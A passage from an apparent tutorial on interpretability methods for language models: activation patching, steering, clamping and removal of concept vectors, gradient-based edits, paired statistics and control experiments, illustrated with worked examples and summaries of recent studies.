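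Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. If the corrupted prompt has already reduced the probability of "Paris" to 2%, a harmful component can lower it by at most 2 percentage points, whereas the logit difference has no lower limit. When Zhang and Nanda replaced tokens in prompts to GPT-2 small, the logit difference detected both attention heads known to work against the right name, while probability detected only one.

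Thavarasa and Sukumar count a change of answer only if the two candidate answers still have a combined probability of at least 30%, because the logit difference can also improve when a patch merely damages the model. With this rule, replacing the activation with a random vector of the same length changed the answer only about 2% of the time.

### Which position to patch

Replacing the activations at all positions after one layer locates nothing, because every later layer then computes exactly what it computed in the other run. So the researcher has to choose a position, and there are two standard choices.

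Because of causal masking, the *last subject token* is the first position that can contain information about the whole subject. Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so for this subject it is the fourth. The model predicts the next word at the *last prompt token*, so everything that influences the prediction has to reach that position.

Punctuation is a less obvious candidate, but a model could store a summary of a sentence at the period that ends it. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested this on short logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" At each layer, they set the activations at the periods and question mark to zero, then kept those and zeroed all the others. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek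 model, and none in Gemma.

They also patched a single period. The base text might begin with "Dave is nice." and the other text with "Ben is purple." They copied the activation at the first period from the second text into the first, then asked the model whether Ben is purple. DeepSeek answered as if it had read the second text in just over 20% of cases at the earliest layers, about 60% at layer 4, and about 20% after that. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the patch had little effect in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, patching the words of the first sentence lost much of its effect at about the same depth, as one would expect if the model moves the sentence's content to the period.

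The experiment is less informative about ordinary language models because Chauhan and colleagues first had to fine-tune all three models on these puzzles. Without fine-tuning, the models answered only 27–45% correctly, with three answers to choose from. They may have learned to rely on punctuation during that training. The models also differed greatly from one another, so it isn't safe to assume that a period holds a summary in a model where this hasn't been tested.

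A researcher can instead use the activations to choose the position. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly the activation at each position aligned with a concept vector. Many positions that people had labelled as containing the concept scored no higher than positions in unrelated inputs, and only the few highest scores were reliable evidence of the concept. On texts labelled with emotions, they detected the concepts with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.45 from the highest-scoring tokens, 0.21 from the last token and 0.19 from a random token. On a set of essays, the F1 scores were 0.64, 0.42 and 0.42.

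The last token was therefore about as informative as a random one. This makes sense for a concept that appears somewhere in a text but has little to do with the next word. Goldberg and colleagues tested only detection in these comparisons, not patching. The highest-scoring position is therefore a good candidate for a patch, but the model may not use the concept there.

### Output language and concept in a translation task

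Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used a layer sweep to separate two things that a translation depends on: the output language and the concept. They gave Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, prompts with five example translations followed by an unfinished one, such as

English: "cloud" - Français: "

The next token should begin the French word "nuage". An answer's score is the sum of the probabilities of the first vocabulary tokens of all the words for a concept in a given language. The experiment excluded pairs of concepts whose words could start with the same token.

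In the main experiment, the two prompts differed in everything relevant. One asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. Dumas and colleagues copied the activation at the last prompt token from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time, and averaged over 200 pairs of prompts. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

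| Layer of the patch | Answer | Concept from | Output language from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | Lemon prompt | Lemon prompt |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian ("limone") | Lemon prompt | Book prompt |
| From about 16 | "book" in Italian ("libro") | Book prompt | Book prompt |

The middle row matters because neither prompt asks for the Italian word for "lemon", so the patch cannot simply have copied an answer. At these layers, the last position already encodes the output language but not yet the concept, which attention can still fetch from the word "lemon" earlier in the prompt.

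Dumas and colleagues think that even before layer 12, where the curve is flat, the position already records that a translation should come next. The model still translated correctly after patches at layers 0–11 when the inserted activation came from a prompt with the same layout but an impossible task (random words in random languages). Performance fell from layer 4 onwards when the activation came from a prompt without any examples. The first sweep could not detect this information because both of its prompts had the same layout.

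#### Patching the source word

If language and concept are separate, patching should also produce "book" in Chinese, the one combination that never appeared. To test this, Dumas and colleagues moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, replacing only that token's activation at layer j and all later layers.

When the replacement started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model output "book" in Chinese with high probability. When it started later, the model output "lemon" again. This change comes at the same depth as the last change in the first experiment. By around layer 16, the final position has begun to read the concept, so replacing the source word after that no longer changes the output.

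#### Averaging a concept over languages

These results fit two explanations. The model might represent the concept independently of language and then express it in Chinese. Or it might have separate German and French representations of "book" and translate each into Chinese by a different mechanism.

To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the source-word activations from prompts with five different input languages: German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Suppose that each activation is the sum of a shared concept part and a language part. The average is then

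mean = concept + (language₁ + … + language₅) / 5

which keeps the concept intact and blurs the language. If the representations were specific to each language, the average should be a mixture that the model handles badly. In fact, the probability of the correct Chinese word went up. Averaging over five sets of examples in the same language pair brought no improvement, so the gain came from mixing languages and not from averaging alone.

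Dumas and colleagues also inserted the averages into a prompt that asked for a definition, and the model wrote definitions at least comparable to those it gave when prompted with the word itself.

This is good evidence for a shared concept, although it does not strictly rule out separate representations for each language. Five language-specific representations could each raise the score of the same Chinese word, and their contributions would add up. The concepts were also simple, mostly nouns that are easy to picture.

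Dumas and colleagues found that averaging also helped in every other model they tried, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Aya 23 8B. The order of the steps was less consistent. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, the middle stage with "lemon" in Italian was weaker, which suggests that the two steps overlap more. They also mention parallel work by Fierro and co-workers, who found the opposite order when multilingual models recalled facts, so language may not come before concept outside this translation task.

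### Request and context at the last position

In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) found a similar division in tasks where the model has to look something up in its prompt. Each prompt contains a context, such as a short story, and a request, such as a question about the city in the story. They designed the tasks so that every request makes sense for every context.

Suppose one prompt tells a story about Christopher in Valencia and asks for the city, while another tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. Variengien and Winsor patched the model by copying the activation at the last position from a prompt like the first into a prompt like the second. In Pythia-2.8b, patching before layer 13 left the answer unchanged, "Bob" in this example. Patching after layer 27 gave the first prompt's answer, "Valencia". Patching at layers 15 and 16 gave "Paris",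 the city in the second story, with the model's normal accuracy on the task.

"Paris" is the correct answer to the first prompt's question when that question is applied to the second prompt's story. The activation at layers 15 and 16 must therefore contain the request but not yet the answer, and the later layers apply the request to the story at the earlier positions. Patching worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the activation reflects the question's meaning and not just the prompt's layout.

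The accuracy of this transfer jumped from 0 to 1 between layers 14 and 15. A single layer is unlikely to process the whole question, so Variengien and Winsor think the model processes most of it at the question's token positions, and attention then moves the result to the last position around layer 15.

They tested 18 models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B, on 15 tasks and kept the 106 model-task combinations in which the model was more than 70% accurate. The same pattern appeared in 98 of them. But this division between layers did not extend to the components inside them. In Pythia-2.8b, some attention heads helped retrieve the city only if it had a particular name, such as Cusco.

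Knowing the layer also let Variengien and Winsor reduce errors caused by distracting text. They added text to the stories, which led the model to name the wrong city, and then patched in the request from a trusted prompt without such text. Accuracy rose from 15.5% to 97.5% in Pythia-12b on the distractor that had lowered its accuracy most, and from 0% to 70.5% in the smaller Pythia-410m on another distractor.

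### Late patches can copy the answer

A few layers before the end of the model, the activation at the final position may already determine the next word almost completely. Variengien and Winsor compare patching at this stage to hard-coding the other prompt's answer. A large effect from such a patch is not evidence that the layer represents the concept under study.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) reports a result open to this objection. Scott and colleagues swapped the activations of ambiguous words such as "bank" between sentences that use the word in different senses. They then compared the model's ten most likely next tokens with those for the sentence the activation came from. For words with unrelated meanings, the overlap in three models was 23–34% in early layers and 95–97% in late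 ones. They conclude that the late activations determine how the model resolves the ambiguity.

The overlap in the last layers can be this high only if the researchers read the prediction at the patched position, where a high overlap is almost guaranteed. The 23–34% overlap in the early layers is also hard to interpret. The researchers selected sentence pairs with an overlap below 40%, so this may be no more than what the two sentences share without a patch. The overlaps of about 66–79% in the middle layers are more informative.

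Prompts in which the concept and the answer point in different directions avoid the problem. Thavarasa and Sukumar used the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". In the base prompt the number is above 5, so the answer is "dog". They took activations at the last token from two prompts with the rule reversed, so that numbers above 5 give "cat":

| Prompt that supplies the activation | Its own answer | Base answer changes to "cat", layers 20–22 | Base answer changes to "cat", layer 23 |
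|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed rule, number above 5 | "cat" | 0% | 99% |
| Reversed rule, number not above 5 | "dog" | 97–100% | 0% |

These figures are for Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. The second row shows the difference most clearly. The prompt that supplied the activation had the answer "dog", but inserting its activation at layers 20–22 made the model say "cat". The activation must have carried the information that the number is not above 5, and the model then applied the base prompt's rule to it. At layer 23, the patch transferred the answer word itself. An ordinary sweep, which uses the same rule in both prompts, would have shown a strong effect at both layers 22 and 23 and hidden this change.

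Patching the digit's own position had its effect at earlier layers. It changed the answer most often at layers 14 and 15, in 83% and 75% of cases, and had no effect by layer 20. The model evidently tests the number where it appears and then passes the result to the last position.

### A whole activation contains more than the concept

Patching a token's activation replaces all the information it holds, including the word's identity, its role in the sentence and its position. A large effect therefore shows that something in the activation matters, but not which part.

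In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia 160M early in training, when it still preferred the wrong name on the task with the repeated name. In "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", they replaced the activation at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5 with one from a sentence that had "Alice" in its place. The average logit difference, correct name minus repeated name, rose from −0.753 to +0.200.

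Inserting a random vector of the same length raised the difference to +0.167, nearly as much as inserting the new name's activation did, so the rise does not show that information about the new name corrected the model. In the fully trained model, the two replacements lowered the difference from +3.790 to −0.333 and −0.336. Removing the old activation therefore explains almost the whole effect, and the content of the new one hardly matters. A comparison with random vectors takes little compute, and a sweep without one cannot distinguish the effect of removing the old activation from the effect of adding new information.

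To find out which feature matters, researchers can replace only part of the activation. If v is a concept vector of length 1, h the activation in the edited run and h′ the one from the other run, the patch along v is

new h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

The harm vector from the earlier example is v = (0.6, 0.8). If h = (4, 3) and h′ = (5, 5), their projections onto v are 4.8 and 7, so the patch adds 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) to h and gives (5.32, 4.76). This activation has the same harm component as h′ and is otherwise the same as h.

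In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method with several directions to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "What month is six months after August?" They trained the directions so that swapping the activations along them between two prompts would swap one chosen variable. For example, they patched from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If the patch transfers only the month, the model should answer December (two months after October) rather than April, the answer to the first prompt.

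At the last token, the patch could transfer the starting month and the number of months separately, each with over 95% accuracy, until just before the layer 18 MLP. Right after that MLP, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and patches for the resulting month began to work. This locates the calculation in that MLP, which patching whole activations could not have done.

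To answer questions about months, the model apparently adds ordinary numbers first and then converts the sum into a month. Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the second month, because 14 is 2 more than 12. Patching in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition problem, could make it answer "14".

Trained directions need to be tested on new material, because they can work only for the examples used in training. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained directions to swap the answers "dog" and "cat" in three models, and the swap worked perfectly on held-out prompts with these two words. The directions were specific to those words rather than a general mechanism for choosing between answers, since their success rate on a new pair of answers was close to zero in every model.

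## Suppressing and activating a concept, and comparing with the clean run

A patch along a concept vector copies the amount of the concept from another run. A researcher can also set the amount directly, lowering it in a suppressed run and raising it in an activated run. Comparing both with a clean run on the same prompt tests whether the output depends on the vector's direction at that place.

"Single token" here means the token position being edited. The concept vector may come from averages over prompts or belong to one vocabulary token, and the basic formulas are the same in either case.

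### Removing, adding and clamping

Let h be the activation at the chosen position and layer, and let v be a concept vector of length 1. The projection v · h is the concept's score. Three edits change it:

removal: new h = h − (v · h) v

steering: new h = h + a v

clamping: new h = h + (k − v · h) v

Removal, also called projecting out, sets the score to 0. Steering adds a to the score, which activates the concept if a is positive and suppresses it if a is negative. Clamping sets the score to a fixed value k.

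A three-dimensional example shows the differences. Let h = (3, 1, 5), and let the source and target concepts have the vectors v_s = (1, 0, 0) and v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The score on v_s is 3, and the score on v_t is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

| Edit | New activation | Score on v_s | Score on v_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean run) | (3, 1, 5) | 3 | 2.6 |
| Remove v_s | (0, 1, 5) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Add 2v_s | (5, 1, 5) | 5 | 3.8 |
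| Subtract 2v_s | (1, 1, 5) | 1 | 1.4 |
| Clamp v_s at 4 | (4, 1, 5) | 4 | 3.2 |

The difference between steering and clamping is easier to see with several prompts. If two prompts have scores of 3 and −1, steering by adding 2 gives 5 and 1, which preserves the natural difference between them, while clamping at 4 gives both a score of 4. Removal is clamping at 0, and a patch along v is clamping at the value from the other run.

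A score of 0 does not always mean that the concept is absent. In the earlier harm example, harmful prompts had an average score of 7 and harmless ones an average of 2. Removal would set a harmful prompt's score to 0, below the harmless average, so clamping it at 2 is a better test of how the model responds when the prompt looks harmless along this direction.

### Side effects on overlapping concepts

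Removing v_s also cut the score on v_t from 2.6 to 0.8, because the two vectors overlap (their cosine is 0.6). If the output changes, either concept could be responsible.

A researcher who wants to keep v_t's score can move h only along the part of v_s that is perpendicular to v_t. That part is v_s − 0.6v_t = (0.64, −0.48, 0), or (0.8, −0.6, 0) when rescaled to length 1. Moving h one unit in this direction raises its score on v_s by 0.8 and doesn't change its score on v_t. Moving it 3.75 units backwards gives (0, 3.25, 5), which scores 0 on v_s and 2.6 on v_t.

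This edit has a length of 3.75 instead of 3, and the required length rises steeply as the vectors get closer in direction. At a cosine of 0.95, removing the same 3 units would take a change of length 9.6. The method also protects only the concepts that the researcher has thought of and has vectors for.

### The coordinate swap

To replace one concept with another, a researcher can exchange their amounts. Let V be the matrix with v_s and v_t as its columns, and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse. The swap is

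c = V⁺h

new h = h + V(s(c) − c)

The two coordinates in c are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to h. The function s swaps them.

In the example, c = (2.25, 1.25), because 2.25v_s + 1.25v_t = (3, 1, 0). The rest of h, (0, 0, 5), is perpendicular to both vectors, and the swap leaves it unchanged. Exchanging the coordinates gives 1.25v_s + 2.25v_t + (0, 0, 5) = (2.6, 1.8, 5). The score on v_s is now 2.6 and the score on v_t is 3. The scores swap too, but only because the two vectors have the same length.

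Written another way, the swap is

new h = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

The swap therefore steers from the source towards the target, with a strength determined by the activation (here 2.25 − 1.25 = 1). The researcher does not need to tune the strength, but the edit is tiny when the two coordinates are nearly equal. If the target's coordinate is already larger, the swap strengthens the source instead.

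*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* replaced Soccer with Rugby using this kind of swap between two J-lens vectors.

### The iLens gradient edit

The edits so far use directions that the researcher fixes in advance. Banayeeanzade and colleagues instead compute a new direction for each activation with iLens. They choose one vocabulary token to represent the concept and calculate its log-odds of being the next word:

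S(h) = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the token's probability. To activate a concept, they aim for a probability of 0.99, which is a log-odds of about 4.6. To suppress it, they aim for 0.01, or about −4.6. With S* for the target log-odds and g for the gradient of S with respect to h, the edit is

new h = h + (S* − S(h)) g / (‖g‖² + ε)

A small change Δ in the activation changes S by about g · Δ. The formula follows from this, because the shortest Δ that produces the required change in S points along g. The constant ε is 0.0001 and matters only when the gradient is almost zero.

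Suppose the target concept in the running example has a log-odds of −3.4 (a probability of about 3%) and the gradient is g = (1.2, 1.6, 0), which points along v_t and has length 2. The log-odds must rise by 8, so the edit adds (8/4)g = (2.4, 3.2, 0), giving (5.4, 4.2, 5). If the gradient were half as long, the edit would be twice as long. Edits are therefore very large for concepts to which the output is barely sensitive.

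The probability p comes from a partly isolated run. For an edit at "Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in", the researchers run "is in" on its own up to the chosen layer and then put the activation from "Tower" in front of it. In the remaining layers, "is" and "in" can receive information from "The" and "Eiffel" only through that activation. The researchers calculate p for the word after "in" because edits worked better when aimed at the final position than at the edited one.

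Finally, they insert the edited activation into an ordinary run with full attention. The resulting probability will usually differ from 0.99 because the formula assumes a linear relationship and the ordinary run includes all the other words.

#### Results

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that the Anthropic researchers had designed. In the first three, they suppressed the original concept and then activated the new one. These edits changed the item a model had selected but not yet named, the unstated middle step in answering a factual question, or the country in questions about capitals and languages. In the fourth task, the model had to name an injected concept.

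They edited one position at one layer, repeated this for each layer and averaged the results. To compute the score, they took the change in how often the new word was among the ten most likely next tokens, subtracted the corresponding change for the original word, and halved the result. If the new word's rate rises by 40 percentage points and the original word's falls by 20, the score is (40 + 20)/2 = 30. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

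| Model | J-lens swap | Gradient edit through the logit lens | Gradient edit through the J-lens | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7 | 3.1 | 10.2 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| OLMo3-7B | 4.7 | 3.9 | 9.4 | 36.4 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 4.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 | 26.6 |

The two middle columns use the same update formula as iLens but take the gradient through a simpler lens. Their scores suggest that the formula explains only part of the improvement over the swap. The swap's low scores do not contradict Anthropic's results, because its researchers applied the swap at all token positions.

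iLens also has an advantage built into the comparison. When the model has to name a sport, the edit raises the log-odds that "Rugby" comes next, and the score measures how highly the model ranks "Rugby" at that point. Any direction that leads to the word would succeed, whether or not the model normally uses it to represent rugby. The task of naming an injected concept has the same problem. iLens scored 17.8 on it in Qwen3.5-9B and the other methods almost 0, but an edit designed to make a model say a word is poor evidence that the model noticed the edit.

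The combined score also hides a difference between suppression and activation. On the factual questions in Qwen3.5-9B, iLens scored 47.1 and the gradient edit through the J-lens 26.1. Separate figures for the original word make it possible to calculate both parts:

| Edit | Original word leaves the top ten | New word enters the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| iLens | 60.9 points | About 33 points |
| Gradient edit through the J-lens | 7.9 points | About 44 points |

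iLens won here because it was much better at removing the original word. It was worse at bringing in the new one. In terms of probability, the original word lost 49 points and the new word gained only about 5. A replacement edit can therefore score well mainly by suppressing the old answer, so it is worth running suppression and activation separately.

### Three runs on the same prompt

A controlled experiment runs each prompt three times:

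1. In the clean run, the researcher leaves the model alone and records the output.
2. In the suppressed run, the researcher removes the concept vector or lowers its score.
3. In the activated run, the researcher adds the concept vector or raises its score.

The prompt, position, layer and decoding method stay the same across runs. Decoding matters because a model that samples tokens at random can give different answers in two clean runs. To avoid this, the researcher can always take the most likely token, or compare the next-token logits before sampling.

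The editing software can also cause a difference between the edited and clean runs. In their experiments on image classifiers, Kousar and Zia (2026, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*) checked for this by running the full editing procedure without changing anything. The predictions were the same as the unmodified model's.

The prompts must also be ones where the edit can measurably change the output. Removing a concept changes little if its score is already near the level of concept-free prompts, and activating a concept cannot visibly raise the probability of an answer that is already at 99.9%. Most experiments therefore need some prompts that contain the concept and some that do not. Suppression is most informative on the first group and activation on the second, but running all three versions on both groups helps check the edit. If removing a concept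 has a large effect on prompts that do not contain it, the edit is probably changing something other than the concept.

### Strength and dose-response

The result of steering depends on the strength a, so one strength is not enough. A dose-response curve shows the effect at several strengths. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is a plausible one:

| Strength a | Change in logit difference | Same, with a random direction | Correct answers on unrelated prompts |
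|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| 2 | +0.9 | 0.0 | 98% |
| 4 | +1.9 | +0.1 | 97% |
| 8 | +3.1 | +0.2 | 88% |
| 16 | +1.4 | +0.9 | 35% |

Up to a strength of 4, doubling the strength roughly doubles the effect, as expected from a small push along a direction the model uses. At 8 the effect is larger, but the model starts to fail on prompts unrelated to the concept. At 16 the model is mostly broken, and a random direction has more than half the effect of the real one, so testing only 16 would reveal little about the concept. A strength of 4 is a sensible choice here. The logit difference should also continue to fall as *a* becomes negative.

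A strength is hard to interpret without a unit. In the harm example, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were 5 units apart, so a = 5 moves a typical harmless prompt's activation to the harmful average. A strength of 50 would push the activation far outside the range the model normally produces. Expressing the strength as a fraction of the activation's length instead makes it easier to compare layers.

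The researcher should choose the strength and layer of the intervention using one set of prompts and report the effect on another. Otherwise the result overstates the effect, because the combination that scores best in noisy measurements does so partly by chance. Trying 5 strengths at each of 32 layers gives 160 combinations. If none of them had a real effect, about 8 would still pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

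### Paired statistics

Because each prompt goes through all three runs, the researcher can compare it with itself. Take five prompts with these logit differences:

| Prompt | Clean run | Suppressed run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 4.9 | −1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | −1.1 |

The average falls from 3.2 to 2.2. The change is nearly the same for every prompt, so the standard error of the average change is only about 0.04. If the two columns had come from different prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2, and a fall of 1 could easily be chance. Five prompts are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real experiment needs many more, with varied wording, because even a hundred prompts from one template may all share the same quirk.

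If the outcome is a right or wrong answer, McNemar's test uses only the prompts on which the two runs disagree. Suppose suppression turns 30 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones. The test statistic is

(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 16

which is well above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The prompts with unchanged answers do not enter the calculation.

Kousar and Zia use both this test and a paired bootstrap. They draw a new sample of images from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the effect. They do this 2,000 times and use the spread of the results to get a confidence interval. Every condition uses the same resampled images, which preserves the pairing.

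### Controls

A reliable difference from the clean run shows that the edit did something. It does not show that the concept was responsible, because almost any large enough change to an activation affects the output. Controls repeat the experiment with one feature of the edit changed:

| Control | What a similar effect would suggest |
|---|---|
| A random direction, with an edit of equal size | Any disturbance of this size would do |
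| The vector of an unrelated concept, with an edit of equal size | Many meaningful directions would do |
| The same edit at another token position | The effect does not depend on the chosen position |
| The same edit at another layer | The effect does not depend on the chosen layer |
| The same edit on inputs whose answer should not change | The edit is not specific to the concept |

A control position must have a path to the output. Otherwise, finding no effect there would not be evidence about where the model represents the concept.

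Adding an unrelated concept is a stricter test than adding a random direction because the model is more likely to respond to it. If adding "rugby" makes a model write about sport, adding "volcano" at the same strength should not. The two concepts should be about equally common and have similar scores in ordinary text, or those differences may affect the comparison.

### Controls in a study of hierarchical concepts

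Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) report several of these controls together in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They studied chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia in five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Their concept vectors represent parents in these chains, such as "part of Japan".

To build the vectors for Llama 3.1 8B, they started from the activation at the last token of a name like "Tokyo" after layer 12. They averaged Jacobians over eight examples to get a linear map that approximates the model's computation from this activation to the parent's name at layer 21. They then applied an approximate inverse of this map to the parent's representation to get a direction at the position of "Tokyo".

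The edit subtracts the old parent and adds the new one:

new h = h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

For Llama 3.1 8B, β is 0.085. In the running example, ‖h‖ is about 5.9, so β‖h‖ is about 0.5. Applying the edit once moves (3, 1, 5) to about (2.8, 1.4, 5), which makes both scores 2.8. This is half the change that the coordinate swap makes. Sakata and colleagues edited only one token position, but at every layer, and the residual stream carries each addition forward.

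They tuned β and the other settings on separate data and tested on different branches of each hierarchy. For locations, they trained and tuned on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and ran the final test on Asia and Africa. They counted an edit as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one, and they call the success rate "causality".

| Edit on Llama 3.1 8B | Causality |
|---|---|
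| Concept vectors, all layers | 0.56 |
| Random direction of equal length, all layers | 0.0014 |
| Concept vectors, layers 1–10 only | 0.40 |
| Concept vectors, layers 12–21 only | 0.04 |
| Concept vectors, layers 21–30 only | 0.002 |

The random directions almost never worked, so the size of the edit cannot explain the success rate. Results were similar in the other three models, where causality was 0.35 to 0.57 for the concept vectors and at most 0.014 for random directions.

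In the layer control, editing from layer 12 onwards had almost no effect, even though the vectors came from activations at that layer. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the information may already have left the entity's position by then, which fits the patching results for subject tokens in other models. A layer that works well for building a vector may therefore be too late for applying it.

#### Side effects

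To measure side effects, Sakata and colleagues applied each edit to an input about a third concept, using only inputs that the model answered correctly without an edit. The side effect is the share of these answers that became wrong. For example, one could apply the edit from Japan to China at "Cairo" and check whether the model still answers "Egypt".

| Source of the concept vectors | Causality | Side effect |
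|---|---|---|
| Linear map between layers | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Linear classifier | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Average activation | 0.16 | 0.06 |

A side effect of 0.21 means that the edit spoiled about one in five answers it should have left alone. Some of these errors may be the intended effect in the wrong place. The edit adds "part of China" to the activation at "Cairo", so a model that then answers "China" has responded to the concept. An error such as "Brazil" would point to more general damage. The side-effect rate counts both kinds of error together.

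The table also does not show which vectors are the most precise. The linear map and the average activations both have about 2.7 times as much causality as side effect. The averages might just have given a weaker edit, and they might have matched the linear map on both measures at a higher strength. A dose-response curve for each method would show whether this is true.

Another test checked whether the edits preserved answers that should stay the same. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and in Asia. On locations in Llama 3.1 8B, the linear-map edit changed the country in 42% of cases, and the region and continent each stayed correct in 85%. The edit using averages changed the country in only 29% of cases and kept the region and continent correct in 87%. An edit that did nothing would score highest on preservation, so a high preservation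 score counts in an edit's favour only if the edit also changes the country.

In the clean run, without any edit, the share of correct answers at the higher levels ranged from 59% to 100%, depending on the model and the domain. Some of the 15% of answers that were wrong after the edit may therefore have been wrong already.

Causality is a fairly lenient measure, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. When Sakata and colleagues ranked all the answer choices in cases where only the direct parent should change, the new parent came first 31% of the time after the edit, up from 1% before it.

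### Size-matched nulls

Random directions are a weak control because they are typically almost perpendicular to any direction the model uses. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given direction. A stricter control would keep more properties of the real edit and remove only its connection to the concept.

Kousar and Zia built such a control for experiments that remove whole blocks from image classifiers. They replaced a block's output with its average over a set of images, which changes the residual stream by a vector Δ. Accuracy might then fall because the model has lost what the block computed, or because that point in the network is fragile and any change as large as Δ would do damage.

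To separate these explanations, they shuffled the coordinates of Δ and added the result at the same place. This size-matched null has the same length as Δ. In a second version, they kept the order but flipped the signs of randomly chosen coordinates, so large values stayed in the coordinates where they normally occur.

In the running example, removing v_s changes h by Δ = (−3, 0, 0). One shuffle gives (0, −3, 0), which takes h to (3, −2, 5). The score on v_s is still 3, but the score on v_t falls to 0.2, even lower than after the real edit. Another shuffle gives (0, 0, −3) and leaves both scores unchanged. Equally valid nulls can therefore have very different effects, so a researcher should average over several. Kousar and Zia used ten shuffles for each block.

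The experiments used all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a single block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and shuffled changes lowered it by nearly as much. The 90% confidence interval for the average difference between the removal and the shuffled changes ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points. Most of the drop therefore came from the size and location of the change and had little to do with what the block had computed.

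In the same test on two other models, the real removal was worse than the null by up to 4.2 points in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point in Swin-T, so the method can detect lost content. These results differ from MambaVision's partly because removing a block from MambaVision did so little damage.

These experiments removed blocks from image models, so they do not show how often the problem affects concept vectors in language models. The argument for the control still applies to language models, because removing a concept also moves the activation by some distance. Dahiya and Blondin's result with the repeated name gives reason for caution in language models, since a random vector had almost the same effect as the activation for a new name.

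#### Matching the size of a removal

Projecting out a random direction is a poor control for projecting out a concept, because the two edits usually differ greatly in size. An activation of length 64 in 4,096 dimensions has a component of about 1 along a random direction. If the concept's score is 20, removing the concept moves the activation about 20 times as far. The right control adds a random vector of the same length as the concept edit, in this case 20, and the researcher has to calculate this length separately for each prompt.

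Even when two edits are the same size, the resulting activations can differ in length. Removing v_s shortens h from 5.9 to 5.1, while a perpendicular change of the same size lengthens it to 6.6. Models rescale activations before each attention and MLP step, so shortening an activation makes whatever remains in it relatively stronger. Rescaling both edited activations to the original length would remove this difference, but the edits may then differ slightly in size.

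### Four possible outcomes

Comparing both edits with the clean run and the controls can give four basic outcomes. In this table, an edit "works" if suppression weakens the behaviour, or activation produces it, clearly more than the controls do.

| | Activation works | Activation does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression works | The concept seems necessary and sufficient for the behaviour | The concept seems necessary, but the behaviour needs something else too |
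| Suppression does not work | The concept seems sufficient, but the model has another way to produce the behaviour | The experiment gives no sign that the behaviour depends on the concept here |

These interpretations are provisional, because an edit can fail even when the model uses the concept, and it can succeed for a reason unrelated to the concept.

Findings of necessity and sufficiency also hold only for the direction, position, layer and prompts that the researcher tested. Suppose a model refuses only when it detects both harm and a request for help. Suppressing the harm concept stops the refusal. Activating it makes the model refuse "How do I open this jar?", which asks for help, but not "The jar is on the table", which doesn't. A researcher who tested only prompts like the first would find harm sufficient, while one who tested only prompts like the second would place the result in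 the upper right cell.

A replacement edit, such as the coordinate swap or the edit from Japan to China, suppresses one concept and activates another in the same run. A changed answer could come from either half, so a replacement edit cannot fill in the table. The researcher has to run each half separately to find out which one changed the answer.

A finding of "does not work" also needs evidence, because a difference that is not statistically significant may be zero, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. Kousar and Zia therefore treat an average effect as equivalent to zero only if its whole 90% confidence interval lies within 0.10 percentage points of zero. A concept experiment could do the same with a margin of, for example, 0.2 in the logit difference. An interval from −0.1 to +0.1 would then support "does not work", but one from −0.3 to +1.5 would be inconclusive, and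 the researcher would need more prompts before placing the result in any of the four cells.

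## What concept edits have changed in model behaviour

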